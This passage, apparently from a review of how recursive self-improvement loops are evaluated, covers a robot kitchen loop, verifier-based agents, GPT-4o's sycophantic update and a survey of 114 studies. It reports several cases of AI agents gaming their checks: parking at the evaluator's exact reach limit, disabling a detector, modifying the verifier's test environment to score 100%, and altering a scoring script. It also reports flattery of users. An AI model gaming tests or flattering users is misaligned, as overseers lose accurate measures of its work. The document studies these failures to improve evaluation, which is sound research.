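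In each round, the robot attempts its tasks and an evaluator that can read the simulator's exact state judges every step. An agent then studies records of the failures, including images from the robot's cameras, and rewrites one of the robot's skills, such as finding or grasping an object. If a skill needs an outside model, another agent can find and install one. People could repair the evaluator, the tests, the loop's memory and the description of the robot's hardware, but Wang's rules barred them from writing skills.

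A rewritten skill had to pass two kinds of test. The loop first replayed the recorded failure with the new skill, then ran the old and new versions in paired trials on fresh scenes and on a held-out task that the agent never saw. Later in the run, Wang added tests on sealed recordings of other failures and on other skills that a change might affect. In principle, this gate is stricter than those of most loops described so far.

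The agents made 847 attempts at a change, and the loop accepted 57 new versions of skills. The robot's results were poor:

| Task | Completed attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge (the target) | 486 | 0 |
| Cabinet | 256 | 0 |
| Sink | 230 | 14 |

Even the 14 successes are doubtful. An intermediate step failed in nine of them, and Wang describes most of the sink successes as accidents in which the gripper opened elsewhere and the object fell into the sink.

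The fridge score started at zero and could not fall, so the run mainly shows changes that passed their tests without helping. But one skill, finding the top shelf, did get worse after improving. A fix for it passed every test in round 36 and worked well at first, but the problem came back as the robot's programs and viewpoints changed.

### The edge of the sphere

Before the robot can grasp an object, it has to park within reach. For much of the run, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. Real reach also depends on the object's direction and on what is in the way. The agent wrote a skill that parked the robot with the object almost exactly at this limit. In 276 recorded successes, the object was between 0.849 and 0.850 metres from the base, and the arm then failed to reach it.

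This error is systematic, so a paired trial that judges parking by the same sphere will pass the skill no matter how many new scenes it is tested on.

The grasp should have exposed the fault, because it fails when the robot is parked too far away. The evaluator did record failed grasps, but the loop attributed each failure to the step where it appeared. When the arm stopped short, the diagnosis was "no grasp contact", which was true but led the agent to rewrite the wrong skill, sometimes for many rounds. Wang recommends judging each step by what it could have achieved from its starting position. If the evaluator's own trial can't reach the object either, the parking is at fault.

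Wang does not regard this as deliberate cheating, since the agent did what the evaluator rewarded. The agent also had a poor description of the robot. The description left out the torso lift, the one mechanism that made the top shelf reachable, and the agents complained 34 times that they lacked such information. The base also moved about 23 times as far per step as described.

### Why the fresh trials missed so much

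Other faults got through because the tests had too few recorded failures to work with. To pass the replay, a new skill had to fix at least 60% of the recorded failures of one kind. Most kinds had only one or two recordings, so a skill that fixed one of two scored 50% and was never tested on the fresh scenes. The loop rejected 119 candidates that had fixed at least one recorded failure.

The same gate could also be far too lenient. When the old skill already succeeded on every fresh scene, the required improvement was zero. Between rounds 40 and 65, the loop accepted 22 changes that had neither won nor lost any comparison on a fresh scene. The evidence for them came from replays of failures that the agent had already studied, and a patch fitted to those recordings would also pass the replays.

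When the old and new skills did perform differently, the difference was often due to chance. Wang's team reran 36 such pairs, and the result held in 19, changed in 16 and could not be measured in one. The simulated robot's contact with objects varies between runs even from the same starting point, so under the later rules a difference counted only if it appeared again.

Many fresh trials also ended before the changed skill had run. In round 60, five of the six fresh trials of a grasping skill never got as far as the grasp. Wang expresses the problem with a short formula. If a change raises the success rate of step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$, the success rate of the whole task rises by

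$$\Delta S = \pi_j\,\Delta p_j \prod_{i>j} p_i$$

where $\pi_j$ is the chance of reaching step $j$ and the product is the chance of completing every later step. Suppose half of all attempts reach the grasp and one successful grasp in ten leads to a finished task. Raising the success rate of the grasp by 40 percentage points then raises that of the task by only 2. Half of the test scenes also say nothing about the grasp, so the improvement is harder to detect as well as less valuable.

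Results on the fridge task were much worse than in this example. From round 66 on, 57% of attempts failed at the first step and only 2.7% completed four steps. A new grasping skill accepted in round 118 won repeated comparisons on a fresh scene and on the held-out task, but none of the next 60 attempts at any task succeeded. Only 20 of those were fridge attempts, and at the earlier rate fewer than one would be expected to complete four steps. The skill may therefore have been a real improvement that could not show up in the task score.

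Since most attempts failed early, most of the evidence was about early steps too. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception.

Better tests alone would not have solved the top-shelf problem, because the installed vision models could find shelves but could not tell which one was the top, and the agent could only change the code around the models. It added rules about edges and recesses until the skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. For one kind of failure with two recorded scenes, the agent made 27 attempts, all of which fixed the same scene but not the other.

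A different type of model, which interprets an image and a sentence together, correctly located the top shelf and the one below it in all four recorded images that Wang tried. The agents installed models of this type only after a person suggested it, and they registered the first ones in a category that the robot's code never called. None of the eleven models that first appeared in the final rounds ran on the robot. The tests for a new model checked that it answered a sample input and did not break anything, and no part of the loop was responsible for making a skill use it.

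### Two human repairs for each accepted change

People made 113 repairs to the evaluator, tests, memory and instructions during the run, about two for every skill change the loop accepted. Most of these repairs corrected what the agents were told, what they remembered or what they were rewarded for.

One repair concerned requests for new models. When a request was saved in one of the two permitted places, the loop mistook it for code, tested it, found that it did not move the robot and recorded it as a failed attempt. This happened 88 times. The agent later declined to work on the affected problem 15 times because its history showed that a request was already on file. To fix this, Wang recorded whether each idea had been tested and rejected, had failed for technical reasons or had never run, and counted only tested rejections against an idea.

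The agents found some of these faults themselves. When an agent refused to change a skill and explained why, it was often describing a real bug in the tests or the evaluator. Wang suggests sending such refusals to whoever maintains the tests, which would take little effort.

Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck. The best evidence is a problem the agent did solve, in which the condiments start outside the robot's view. At first the evaluator misreported the cause of the resulting failures. Once people corrected it, the agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a working search skill by round 16. But this was one run in one simulated kitchen, and both the agents' model and the tests changed during the run. Wang acknowledges that a different agent or more computing power might have finished the task.

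### False passes that become instructions

Wang argues that software loops meet most of these conditions with almost no extra effort, because software tests are exact and easy to repeat. That holds only when the tests are good, and many software agents rely on a model's judgment instead of tests.

In *RSIAgent*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that practises with unfamiliar software and saves notes for later tasks. One agent sets exercises, an actor attempts them and a verifier decides whether the result is acceptable. To guard against shared errors, the system by default uses different models for the actor and the verifier, and the verifier inspects the files and screens directly without access to the actor's reasoning or notes.

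Even so, the verifier passed some work that failed the official rubric, including forms with values that nothing in the task supported. It can confirm that the expected output exists but still miss a requirement or accept a wrong interpretation of one.

These false passes did further damage because the actor learns from them. In the form-filling runs that Zhu and colleagues inspected, it had saved rules that treated a missing-data marker as a valid answer, or unavailable information as a "no". In later attempts, the actor followed these rules instead of asking for the missing facts. Further practice did not correct the rules, because the exercises never required the actor to request information from a user.

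The official rubric caught the mistakes, but by design the agents never saw its scores. This kept the rubric protected as a test but left the bad rules in place. A loop could use a few outside verdicts to correct its notes and save the rest for the final measurement.

Zhu and colleagues chose these cases to explain failures, so the cases do not show how often the verifier is wrong. The system as a whole earned full marks on more tasks with practice than without. The number rose from 31 to 35 of 82 on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of desktop computer work, and from 33 to 34 of 67 on Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional tasks.

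Part of that rise may come from how tasks were selected for practice. In one documented group, Zhu and colleagues gave extra practice only on tasks that first scored below full marks, and tasks without a new result kept their old scores. This gave tasks that had failed through bad luck another chance but left lucky passes in place. The totals do include tasks whose scores fell after practice.

Anthropic uses a similar division of labour to build web applications. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes one Claude agent that writes the application and another that operates it in a browser and criticises it. Agents that graded their own output had overrated mediocre work, and a separate evaluator tuned to be sceptical gave more useful feedback. The evaluator also has better evidence because it can click a button and see what happens. But both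 agents are Claude, so gaps in its knowledge may mislead both.

### An outside score that changed the search

One loop was misled only briefly because it had a second score. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public logic-puzzle competition. In each round, seven agents tried different changes to the training data and settings, while an eighth ran the unchanged baseline to estimate how much scores varied by chance. The loop measured its own development score and also read the competition's leaderboard. The table gives both scores, with round 0 as the starting point.

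| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The development and leaderboard scores rose together for two rounds and then diverged. In round 3, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, and raised the score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The development score reached a record, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. In another trial, an agent gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The model got worse at them on the development set, but its leaderboard score did not fall.

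A loop that used only the development score would have recorded round 3 as its best. This loop revised its instructions for round 4 to request changes that might lower the development score but improve the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final model scored 0.86, against 0.87 for the best human entry.

Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the loop, which revised what it counted as evidence, but the loop may simply have followed its rules. The fixed instructions for the agent directing the search already ranked the leaderboard above the development score and told it to monitor the gap between them. This second interpretation is more useful to a developer, because anyone can write such a rule.

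The design also limited the harm from a misjudged recipe by starting every round from the same training code, which people had checked. No winning recipe ever replaced that code, so a bad recipe could still influence later instructions, but later candidates did not inherit its code.

The last round gained only 0.01 in a single, unrepeated run, which is weak evidence that the new strategy was better. The gap in round 3 is much larger and harder to attribute to chance. Because the loop used the leaderboard to direct the search, a longer run would need new puzzles to measure the final model.

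### Releases that people approved

In the next two cases, people rather than an automatic rule decided whether a new version should replace the current one. The gate has the same form, because the company still compares the two versions and looks at the test results before deciding.

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew it because users complained that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI explained in a longer account on 2 May that it had changed how it trained the model, in part by rewarding answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

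Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, users seemed to like the update. Some expert testers, however, said the model felt slightly "off", but OpenAI released the update anyway.

OpenAI says the automated evaluations, which should have caught the fault, were not broad or deep enough to detect flattery. The A/B tests probably shared a bias with the training. If people enjoy agreement, they reward it with a thumbs-up during training and prefer it again in the test. In the audit equation, $\lambda$ would be close to 1, and testing the update on more users would only have made the wrong result look more certain.

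According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article, the testers came closest to identifying the problem, although they were told to focus on tone and style and had no explicit instructions about flattery. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the testers. That is easier to say in hindsight, because testers may have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. A single case also isn't enough to estimate how many good releases a tester veto would block.

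In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised wider user testing before release and more evaluations. An evaluation for flattery should stop this fault from returning. It will do less against faults that nobody has thought to test for, and the same is true of the monitors that Codex wrote from known failures in Seaquest.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, reported that three bugs in the systems that run Claude had lowered the quality of some answers during August and early September. Anthropic's evaluations did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that scores only the final result misses mistakes that the model recovers from. The bugs were also outside the model, so checking the model before its release could not have prevented them.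 Catching them required monitoring the service in use.

### When a benchmark rejects correct work

Many of the loops in earlier sections take their scores from public benchmarks, which have faults of their own. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Those tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the rest, but the 59.4% rate does not apply to all 500 tasks because the audited ones were selected as likely to have problems.

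A test can reject correct work by requiring a detail that the task never mentions, such as a particular function name. For a single measurement, this only makes the score too low. In a loop, it also affects which candidates survive. Suppose a benchmark has 84 sound tasks and 16 whose tests require an unstated detail:

| | Sound tasks passed | Faulty tasks passed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 70 | 2 | 72 |
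| Candidate | 67 | 8 | 75 |

The candidate has become worse at the sound tasks, but the loop accepts it because it matches more of the unstated details. The candidate could match them by imitating the style of the original projects or by recalling their solutions. Recall is a realistic possibility because OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

Faulty tasks also make up a growing share of an agent's failures as it improves, because it solves the sound tasks and keeps failing the faulty ones. A loop like the Darwin Gödel Machine chooses a failed task and asks a model what to change. If its failures resembled OpenAI's sample, more than half of those requests would start from a test that rejects correct work. The model would then propose a fix for a weakness the agent may not have.

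Tests in the same benchmarks have also had the opposite fault of accepting work they should reject. Zhang, Bai and colleagues, who developed Veritas, cite an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench. The official verifier ran its tests in an environment that the agent's patch could modify, then accepted the output. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine agent that disabled its detector, the exploit interfered with the scoring.

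Running the tests where the agent cannot alter them would block that exploit, but it would not fix a test that checks for the wrong behavior. Zhang, Bai and colleagues note that SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench were both released, audited by outsiders and then repaired. A loop that adopts the repaired tasks has to rescore its current version on them before it can compare the next candidate with it.

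## A survey of how published loops are evaluated

The failures in those reports are known because someone looked for them and reported them. Chen and colleagues reviewed 114 studies of self-improving systems to find out how often researchers run tests that could reveal such failures. They recorded which tests each study reports, but did not count regressions. If a study doesn't report a test, its loop could have lost abilities without the paper showing it.

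### Choosing and coding the studies

Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173 posted by 17 October 2026, 106 of them since the start of September. A paper qualified if it ran an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement, even if the loop fell short of its authors' aims. This left 114 studies, of which 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving and 24 mention the idea only as motivation.

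The search is easy to repeat, but it misses loops that go by other names, including the Darwin Gödel Machine and Zhou's experiment with a model judging its own answers. It also misses work that companies do not publish. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* notes the same gap in its own, larger collection.

An AI assistant read each paper and answered 30 questions about it, such as whether the final test used tasks that had not been used to choose a version. It noted where in the paper it found support for its answers. A test that the paper does not mention counts as absent, although the researchers may have run it.

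A human coder then answered the same questions for 30 randomly chosen studies without seeing the assistant's answers. The human and the assistant disagreed on 177 of 900 answers. A third reader, who did not know which answers came from the assistant, sided with the human on 174 of those 177.

That is a poor result for the assistant, but the lopsided count may exaggerate the problem. Chen and colleagues had already used the disagreements to clarify their coding rules. If the third reader worked from the new rules, that may have favoured the human's stricter interpretation.

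The final data use the third reader's decisions for the 29 sampled studies that remained eligible. For the other 85, the assistant redid the affected answers under the new rules, and nobody checked most of its answers individually.

### What the studies test

The table gives the main counts for the 90 studies and the corresponding shares in the human-checked sample. The last column shows how well the assistant's first answers agreed with the human's, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement).

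| What the study reports | 90 studies | Human-checked sample (29) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test beyond the development tasks | 81 (90%) | 83% | 0.44 |
| A test on tasks untouched by selection | 54 (60%) | 41% | 0.36 |
| Protected scores at several rounds | 39 (43%) | 45% | 0.57 |
| Development and protected scores for the same rounds | 10 (11%) | not given | not given |
| Two or more runs of the whole loop, with protected tests | 20 (22%) | 14% | 0.87 |
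| A comparison method with an equal budget | 33 (37%) | 34% | 0.25 |
| A null control | 17 (19%) | 28% | 0.33 |
| An acceptance rule that allows for noise | 17 (19%) | 14% | 0.14 |

Seven studies in the sample mention recursive self-improvement only as motivation. Of the other 22, 45% used tasks that played no part in selection, and 14% repeated the loop with protected tests. Chen and colleagues define "protected" more loosely when counting repeated runs and scores at several rounds, accepting tests that are only partly separate from selection.

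Nearly all the studies test their systems on something beyond the development tasks, but in 27 of the 90 the separation between test and development tasks is incomplete or unclear. Of these 27, fourteen also used the test tasks to choose between versions, five based only part of their main result on separate tasks, and eight do not explain how the test tasks relate to the loop.

The true share of studies with fully independent tests is probably below 60%. The recorded share is 64% among the 85 studies outside the sample and 41% among the 29 inside it. Since the sample was random, the assistant most likely credited too many studies with independent testing, though some of the gap could be chance because the sample is small. The figure for repeated runs is more trustworthy because the assistant and the human agreed on it in 97% of cases.

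Even a fully independent test at the end of a run can miss a regression along the way. If a system gains 10 points by round 2 and loses 6 by round 5, comparing the first and last versions shows a 4-point improvement. Independent test scores from several rounds would reveal the loss, and development scores from the same rounds would show whether the loop's own measure had missed it. Only one study in nine reports both.

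Repeating the whole loop is expensive, which may explain why so few studies do it. About half of the 90 studies give some measure of uncertainty for their main result, but only 23 report more than one run. So at least half of these measures must describe something other than variation between runs, such as variation in repeated scoring of one finished system. Repeated scoring shows how precisely researchers measured that system, but not whether another run would have produced a worse one.

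Null controls and noise-aware acceptance rules deal with luck more directly, and each appears in fewer than one study in five. Any rule that uses repeated evaluation or a margin for noise counts as noise-aware here, so some of the 17 studies with such rules have much weaker protection than REUSE. The low kappa for this question is another reason to treat the count as approximate.

In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests, and eight of those studies report no fixed reference to govern the changes. In those eight, scores could rise because the evaluator became more lenient. The exact counts are also uncertain, because the assistant and the human agreed only slightly more often than chance on how evaluators changed (kappa = 0.20).

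Better-known work has similar gaps. Chen and colleagues applied the same questions to 20 established systems, most of which their search had not covered. Nine were tested on tasks that were not used for selection, five had repeated runs with protected tests, and none had an acceptance rule that allowed for noise. The Darwin Gödel Machine had none of the three.

Evaluation practice may be improving. Among studies that appeared from September 2026 on, 66% had fully independent tests, compared with 46% of earlier ones. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from −3 to 40 percentage points, so the data are also compatible with no change.

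### Studies whose two scores disagreed

In 24 of the 114 studies, gains in the development score carried over only partly, or not at all, to tests outside the loop. Chen and colleagues sort them into four types:

| What happened | Studies |
|---|---|
| The two scores disagreed about the same systems | 11 |
| The gain shrank on the protected test or did not carry over to a different kind of task | 5 |
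| The gain reversed in later rounds or did not recur in other runs | 7 |
| An agent altered a script that scored the protected test | 1 |

Many of these are not regressions. The kitchen robot and A-Evolve-Training are both in the first group, and their outside scores stalled rather than fell. The seven reversals include clearer losses. One agent's harness scored below its starting version on two held-out benchmarks after five iterations. DataFoundry, a system that prepares training data, was at its best after two rounds, and its score on finance tasks fell from 66.1 to 58.3 after a third. In six of the 24 studies, the disagreement concerned a competing method, a rejected candidate or a deliberately weakened version, not the proposed system.

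These counts don't give a failure rate. Of the 90 studies that call their own system recursively self-improving, 22 report a disagreement, but another 64 do not report scores that could show one. Dividing 22 by 90 would count those 64 as successes. Dividing by the 26 that could show a disagreement gives 85%, which is misleadingly high because researchers who find a disagreement have a reason to publish both scores, while those who find none may report only the final result.

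Calculating a real rate would require both scores from every loop in a defined group, whatever the outcome. Chen and colleagues cite a small example, *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2026). In that controlled study, 9 of 11 skills that a loop selected on validation tasks also improved test performance.

### Better systems and better improvers

Some researchers make the stronger claim that the procedure for producing changes has itself improved. A rising score is not enough to support this, because the procedure and the system it works on change together. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a later version can score higher because of accumulated experience or a stronger starting system.

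Suppose any version of the procedure would add 1 point to the original system and 8 points to the round 5 system, perhaps because an earlier repair made others possible. The gain per round would then grow from 1 point to 8 although the procedure had not improved. The procedure could even get worse without anyone noticing, if the system had become easier to improve.

The direct test is to give the old and new procedures identical copies of one system and the same budget, then compare the results on a protected test. Of the 90 studies, 26 claim a better procedure and 23 of those report some related comparison, but only four ran this test. In the MetaRSI system, the updated procedure added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. The test does not always show an improvement. In the study of the research agent AIDE², an agent discovered by the loop and one designed by people each ran three times,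 ending at 0.780 and 0.782. The developers called this result inconclusive.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends reporting the gain from each procedure as well as the difference between them. If the old procedure lowers a system's score by 3 points and the new one lowers it by 1, the new procedure is 2 points better but still causes a regression.

### What other surveys recommend

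Other surveys from 2026 recommend many of the tests that Chen and colleagues counted. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: a survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recommends sealed test tasks, scheduled tests during the run, repeated runs, and comparisons of old and new procedures from the same starting point. It is a different work from the survey of 1,250 papers with the same main title. *Diving into Reliable Self-Evolving Agents* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) matches the outside test to the part of the system that the loop changes.

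The most common recommendation is to keep the final test separate from the loop's decisions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) distinguishes the check that accepts updates from a protected evaluator that later measures their effects. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) describes tests during which the system cannot update itself, so it cannot learn from the test tasks while attempting them.

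Several surveys also call for comparisons with equal resources. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends comparing the updated agent with a frozen one under matched conditions, so that gains from extra attempts, more computing or familiarity with the tasks are not mistaken for improvement in the agent. In the count above, just over a third of the studies include a comparison method with an equal budget.

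The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* ranks evaluators by type, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's evaluation of its own work at the bottom. *Agentic Evolution*, a Microsoft survey of roughly 300 papers, focuses on whether the signal that drives improvement stays reliable as the system changes.

Chen and colleagues say that if a model grades the final test, researchers should state how that model is related to the loop's own judge and measure its agreement with a reference on outputs produced after optimisation. A check on early outputs can make a judge look too reliable, as in Zhou's experiment.

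The surveys' agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, because they draw on much of the same literature and Chen and colleagues based their questions partly on two of the other surveys. The surveys' counts also do not show whether loops with these safeguards regress less often, so the case for the safeguards still rests on the mathematics and the experiments.

Chen and colleagues finish with a reporting standard that depends on what a study claims. Every study should state how it chose the version it reports, how many candidates and runs it tried, what resources they used, and any human repairs. If the evaluator changed, the study should also give scores on a fixed reference. A study claiming that gains build up should report development and protected scores at rounds chosen in advance, and one claiming repeatability should report at least two full runs and the spread between them.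 Other requirements apply only where relevant, such as a null control or a noise-aware rule when a loop scores many candidates.

Neither this standard nor the survey's 30 questions cover losses on individual tasks, but *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* recommends reporting regressions alongside gains. A study that reports only gains could meet the standard and show a real rise from 70 completed tasks to 74 without mentioning six tasks that the new version can no longer do.
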